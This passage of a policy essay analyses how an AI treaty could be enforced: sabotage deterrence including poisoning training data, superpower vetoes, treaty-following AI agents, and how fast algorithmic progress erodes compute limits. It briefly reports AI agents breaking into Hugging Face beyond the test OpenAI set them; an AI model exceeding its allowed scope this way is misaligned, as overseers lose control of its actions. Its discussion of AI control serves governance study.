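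Licences have an advantage over attacks because the other states could stop the departing state's chips simply by doing nothing. But licences would cover only new chips, and a government would be reluctant to let a rival switch off computers that its own hospitals or army relied on. The rival might use that power in a trade dispute, or hackers might find a way to use it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

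Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they predict that a state will sabotage any rival project that might produce a superintelligence, because the system would endanger that state whether the rival kept or lost control of it. This is the mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) mentioned earlier, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think a treaty is useless without the threat of force, because armies want the capabilities it would ban.

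MAIM also proceeds in steps. A state's spies first read a company's messages or break into its employees' phones. Insiders or hackers then corrupt the training data, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs badly. If this is not enough, the state can openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors think bombing will probably be unnecessary.

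They expect the threat to work because large AI projects are hard to protect. Missiles can destroy any data centre above ground. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Defending a company against a great power's spies could take years and drive away many of the company's foreign researchers. If leaders on both sides understand this, neither side has much reason to start a project it expects to lose.

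Deterrence of this kind could cover states that had refused to join a treaty as well as members that cheated. But a rival cannot sabotage a project it does not know about, and the clusters of several hundred to a few thousand chips that are hard for inspectors to find would be hard for spies to find too. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, because a government that can prove its data centres are harmless is less likely to have them sabotaged. This seems right for large sites, but it also means MAIM would need much of the verification a treaty needs.

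It is also unclear what should provoke an attack. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but AI research becomes automated gradually, and nobody has agreed how much automation is too much. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that a state should expect sabotage if any one of its rivals finds the project unacceptable. The most nervous rival would therefore decide whether an attack happens, as the most optimistic actor did in the unilateralist's curse. If four states each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmless data centre for a dangerous one and attacking it, there is a 34% chance that at least one will attack.

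Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack and how. They also propose putting data centres far from cities, to limit deaths if the centres are attacked. But as these rules became clearer, they would increasingly resemble an unwritten treaty.

Another weakness of secret sabotage as a deterrent is that the target may not recognize it. Training runs often fail on their own, which *Superintelligence Strategy* counts as an advantage because it hides the saboteur. But a company that blames a software bug will fix the bug and try again. To deter the next attempt, the saboteur has to reveal the sabotage, and the other side may then retaliate.

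*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to deterrence because it would slow both sides down. But it warns that companies may eventually make their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. That would leave only the threat of a missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest an agreement not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. A government would then have to deliberately leave its most valuable AI projects open to attack, and thieves could exploit some of the same weaknesses as saboteurs.

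### Who would stop the United States or China?

The UN Security Council cannot punish a permanent member for breaking or leaving an AI treaty, because each permanent member can veto sanctions or the use of force against itself. Even trade law, which has some of the strongest enforcement, depends on the cooperation of powerful states. The United States refused to approve new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which left it unable to hear cases in 2019, so a country that lost a dispute could stall the ruling by appealing.

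The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China similar protection. A challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole executive council, which at first consists only of those two countries, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a council of fifteen states, including the United States and China, that could approve an inspection by majority vote. Neither country would have a veto. This rule is better for catching a superpower that breaks the treaty, but the superpowers are less likely to accept it.

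In practice, each of the two states would have to restrain the other. In arms control, the usual way to do this is to leave the treaty once the other side has broken or left it. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 because it had concluded that Russia was breaking it, and both countries were then free to deploy the missiles it had banned. In the race example, a state that put the risk at 5% would restart its own project if its rival cheated, since it would expect −27.8 if both raced and −52.5 if only the rival did. A state that put the risk at 50% would do worse by joining the race, so its threat to join would not be credible. The government most afraid of superintelligence is therefore the least able to use this threat, and would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or force.

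Would a nuclear power really attack another one's data centres? Suppose a rival's project has some chance of causing a catastrophe. An air strike has an 80% chance of stopping it but a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, which the attacker considers equally bad. Secret sabotage works only half the time, with a 0.5% chance of war. (These figures are invented.)

| Risk the attacker sees in the project | Total risk if it does nothing | Total risk with sabotage | Total risk with an air strike |
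|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 9% |

A government that puts the project's risk at 5% would make itself less safe by bombing it, and its rival could guess that. For a government that puts the risk at 20%, a strike cuts the total risk by more than half. But if the chance of war were 20% instead of 5%, even that government would do better not to strike. Sabotage lowers the total risk in both rows, so a threat to sabotage is easier to believe.

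History gives more reason to doubt threats of bombing. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it, although China did not yet have a bomb to retaliate with. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to be more willing to use force once they understand what superintelligence could do. They may be right, but a threat also has to convince the other side. A government that thinks its own project is safe may not believe that anyone would risk a nuclear war to stop it.

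### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

All these measures are meant to change a government's mind or destroy its equipment. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes instead that states build their treaty commitments into the AI agents that work for them. Such an agent would obey its government's instructions unless they required it to violate a particular treaty. If a minister ordered treaty-following agents to plan a secret training run, the agents would refuse, so nobody would need to punish the government afterwards.

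This could make some promises easier to believe. A country that leads in AI might offer to share its future profits with countries that agree to stay behind, but those countries could not force it to pay once it became much stronger. They would have more reason to trust the offer if the leader's AI agents were bound to carry it out. The proposal could also help expose small secret projects, which are hard to detect partly because AI systems may replace most of the staff. If every capable agent refused forbidden work, such a project would need more people, any of whom might reveal it.

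*Treaty-Following AI* proposes making states legally responsible for what their AI agents do, so that a government can't blame its software. The agents would interpret the treaty by the ordinary rules of international law, or by special rules with a tribunal to settle doubtful cases. The proposal focuses on agents that states use and leaves private companies' agents for later.

Treaty-following AI depends on developers being able to keep agents within set limits, which they cannot yet do reliably. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went beyond the test that OpenAI had set them. If developers could guarantee that a very capable system would never break a treaty, they would also have solved much of the control problem that makes superintelligence dangerous. A government could still secretly retrain its agents to ignore the treaty, or give the forbidden work to people. Other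 states would therefore still need inspectors to check which agents it was really using.

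## How long could an incomplete AI treaty hold?

Even if every party complies with an AI treaty, its limit on training compute protects people less each year, because algorithmic progress lets a permitted training run produce a more dangerous model. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. Most newer estimates are higher, and if the highest is right, the draft treaty's limits would become obsolete in little more than a year.

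### How fast do training methods improve?

The assumption of a threefold fall comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), that study used data from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Later stages, in which developers teach a model to reason, have since become much more important.

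Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need e^(Δb/k) times less compute for the same capability. The central values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which means the compute needed falls about sixfold each year. This factor depends heavily on which of Meta's models one uses, and its full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

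Developers may progress faster when they copy a capability that somebody else has already reached, partly because they can train a small model on a larger one's answers. (Ho and colleagues left out models that they knew had learned this way.) *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures this kind of progress using models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a level fell by a median of 16 times a year, and by nearly 60 times in an average that gave more weight to levels with more models. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed a model that the company had released seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is a pace of about 40 times a year.

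A critic in the comments thought this method was unreliable because developers may have trained newer models to do well on the tests, and because some models score higher by using more compute for each answer. But the critic agreed that 3 was too low for catching up.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the estimates, with their margins of error, range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

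### When a dangerous model falls below the limit

Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁴ operations today, the draft treaty's limit. Once it takes fewer than 10²², anyone may train such a model without approval or monitoring. If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of r each year, this will take ln 100 / ln r years.

| Yearly fall in compute required | Years at that pace | Years at half the pace | Years at a tenth of the pace |
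|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 | 42 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 | 17 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 | 11 |

By then a single H100 could train the model in about four months. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, the compute it requires would fall to the draft's limit in the same number of years, and would take that long again to fall low enough to avoid monitoring.

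Better chips also make training cheaper. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before. If better methods also cut the computing power a training run needs to a third each year, the cost of the run falls a hundredfold in 3.4 years, compared with 4.2 years from better methods alone.

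### Would progress continue at the same pace?

The shortest times in the table depend on four assumptions, any of which could be wrong. These are that a treaty would not slow research, that progress is steady, that it helps small and large training runs equally, and that dangerous capabilities follow the same trend as test scores.

The highest estimates probably don't apply to superintelligence, because they describe how quickly developers catch up with an existing model, and during a halt nobody would have a superintelligence to learn from. They are more relevant to what the best current models can already do, such as finding flaws in software.

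A cap on compute would also slow progress if the most valuable methods help mainly in large training runs. Most current language models use a design called the transformer. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, an older design needed 6 times as much compute as the transformer in very small runs, and 26 times as much in runs thirty times larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer and one other change that also depends on scale. Epoch AI cautions that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations and that the researchers extrapolated to runs a hundred thousand times larger.

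Barnett is less hopeful about caps. In his study, mentioned earlier, eight H100s were enough for about half of the 36 innovations behind two leading models, and a quarter needed almost no computation. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, though he counted only the experiments in published papers, not failures or later tests at larger scale.

The transformer is one of Barnett's 36 innovations. Its inventors' experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the sixteen chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could repeat them in under an hour. Somebody could therefore still invent the next transformer under a cap, though the cap could prevent them from discovering how valuable it was.

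Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average historical rate. A similar discovery could suddenly make the treaty's limits too high. AI companies are also trying to automate their research, so progress could accelerate even if fewer people worked on it.

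### Banning the research

Scher and colleagues would limit research as well as compute, although they call such limits "normally a bad idea". Their draft would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, climate models or self-driving cars, would stay legal. An international office would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision, and it could revise the restrictions as the field changed. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

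The number of people affected depends on how widely governments apply the rules. Perhaps a few hundred researchers are critical to frontier AI, and the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The companies that make the relevant hardware have roughly a million employees, though Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could monitor those companies rather than each engineer.

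The restrictions on these people could be severe. Officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in their offices. They would also rely heavily on informants to check for secret research. A professor could break the law by teaching or publishing a better training method, and Scher expects penalties could include prison.

The United States has restricted ideas before. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech. Until 1996 the United States also controlled exports of encryption as if it were a weapon. Encryption now protects online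 banking, which is a reason to worry that broad controls will hold back useful work.

Scientists sometimes accept narrow bans voluntarily. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, biologists agreed not to do certain experiments, such as copying genes from very dangerous microbes. But those bans still allowed most genetics research, while the draft AI treaty would forbid the main aim of the leading companies.

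The exception for particular applications may also be hard to apply. The transformer's inventors introduced it mainly as a better way to translate languages, so their work might have counted as permitted research. If officials closed this gap by banning any method that could be useful more generally, they would stop a lot of harmless work.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and computers, but reply that an obedient superintelligence would give the few people who controlled it far more power. This is a good answer to somebody who expects superintelligence soon, but somebody who doesn't would expect the restrictions to do great harm to science and liberty while preventing little.

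### Lowering the limits instead

Governments could leave research unrestricted and tighten the limits on compute as methods improve. The draft treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately, for thirty days, unless the executive council objected. By comparison, adjustments under the Montreal Protocol take about six months to bind the parties. If methods became 60 times more efficient each year, the compute needed for the same result would fall nearly eightfold in six months.

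The harder problem is that lower limits apply to more people. If methods improved threefold each year, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from sixteen H100s to one after two and a half years to keep the largest of them from becoming more dangerous. They would have to do so after one year if methods improved 16-fold each year, and after eight months if they improved 60-fold. Very few hobbyists own sixteen H100s, but many university departments and small companies could be using one. If the limit had to fall further, inspectors would have to consider gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

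A research ban would heavily burden tens of thousands of specialists, while lowering the limits would eventually require governments to monitor millions of ordinary computer owners. If progress is as fast as 16-fold a year, lowering the limits alone would fail quickly. If it is closer to 3-fold, or a cap on compute slows it further, governments might manage for several years without banning research.

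Neither policy binds a state outside the treaty. Suppose building a superintelligence with today's methods would take 10²⁷ operations, and an outsider has 1,000 H100s. In a year of training with 8-bit numbers, the chips would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, too few by a factor of 32. If better methods cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 3 each year, they would close this gap in 3.2 years. At a factor of 16 a year, they would close it in about 1.3 years. If most of the world's researchers had stopped and the rate had dropped to a factor of 1.5 a year, it would take about 8.5 years.

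Taking away nine-tenths of the outsider's chips would add 5.7 years at the slowest of these paces but only ten months at the fastest. Chip controls therefore delay the outsider much longer when research is slow. But the outsider does not have to invent better methods itself, since it can use any that others publish.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett says algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. A dangerous model would be just as hard to get rid of. It might take 10,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the largest open models are about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, even if they have not decided whether to halt AI.

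### What is the delay worth?

A treaty that failed after ten years could still be worthwhile if people used the time to make AI safer, strengthen defences and persuade more states to join. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe. They would want researchers to have several years of success in solving safety problems before the pause is lifted.

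Some AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of this safety research. If they can, a short pause might be enough, provided it came when the systems were good enough to help but not yet dangerous. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, and that more capable ones may be unsafe to rely on.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which supports a treaty, also describes how a partial one could backfire: cautious developers slow down "while the reckless race ahead". Suppose that without a treaty a careful developer would build the first superintelligence, with a risk of catastrophe c. Under the treaty it stops, and a reckless outsider builds one later with a higher risk q, unless the treaty prevents it. The treaty lowers the total risk only if its chance of stopping the outsider is greater than 1 − c/q. (The figures below are invented.)

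| Risk with a careful developer | Risk with a reckless developer | Chance of stopping the outsider that the treaty needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |

The views of MIRI's leaders, who expect a superintelligence to be disastrous whoever builds it, are close to the last row. For them, even an unreliable treaty is worth trying. Somebody who believes careful companies can mostly control their systems is closer to the first row, and should support only a treaty that would almost certainly hold.

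This comparison favors racing by assuming that the careful developer would stay careful with rivals close behind, and that its success would prevent the reckless one from building a superintelligence later. It also leaves out what people would learn during the delay. If safety research reduced the outsider's risk by a tenth each year, and the outsider used that research, the risk would fall from 50% to 20% in nearly nine years.

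An incomplete halt is therefore most likely to help if it includes every developer near the frontier and keeps the rest short of chips until safety research produces results. It is most likely to do harm if a less careful developer is only months behind and the outcome depends heavily on how careful developers are. A halt by the United States alone could easily meet these harmful conditions, since the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

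A halt could also end suddenly after holding for years. The draft treaty lets data centres keep running existing models, so their chips would still be available. If secret research had tripled the efficiency of AI methods every year for four years, each chip could do as much as 81 could when the treaty began. A government that abandoned the treaty might then advance very quickly. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of ending the treaty to build a superintelligence themselves.
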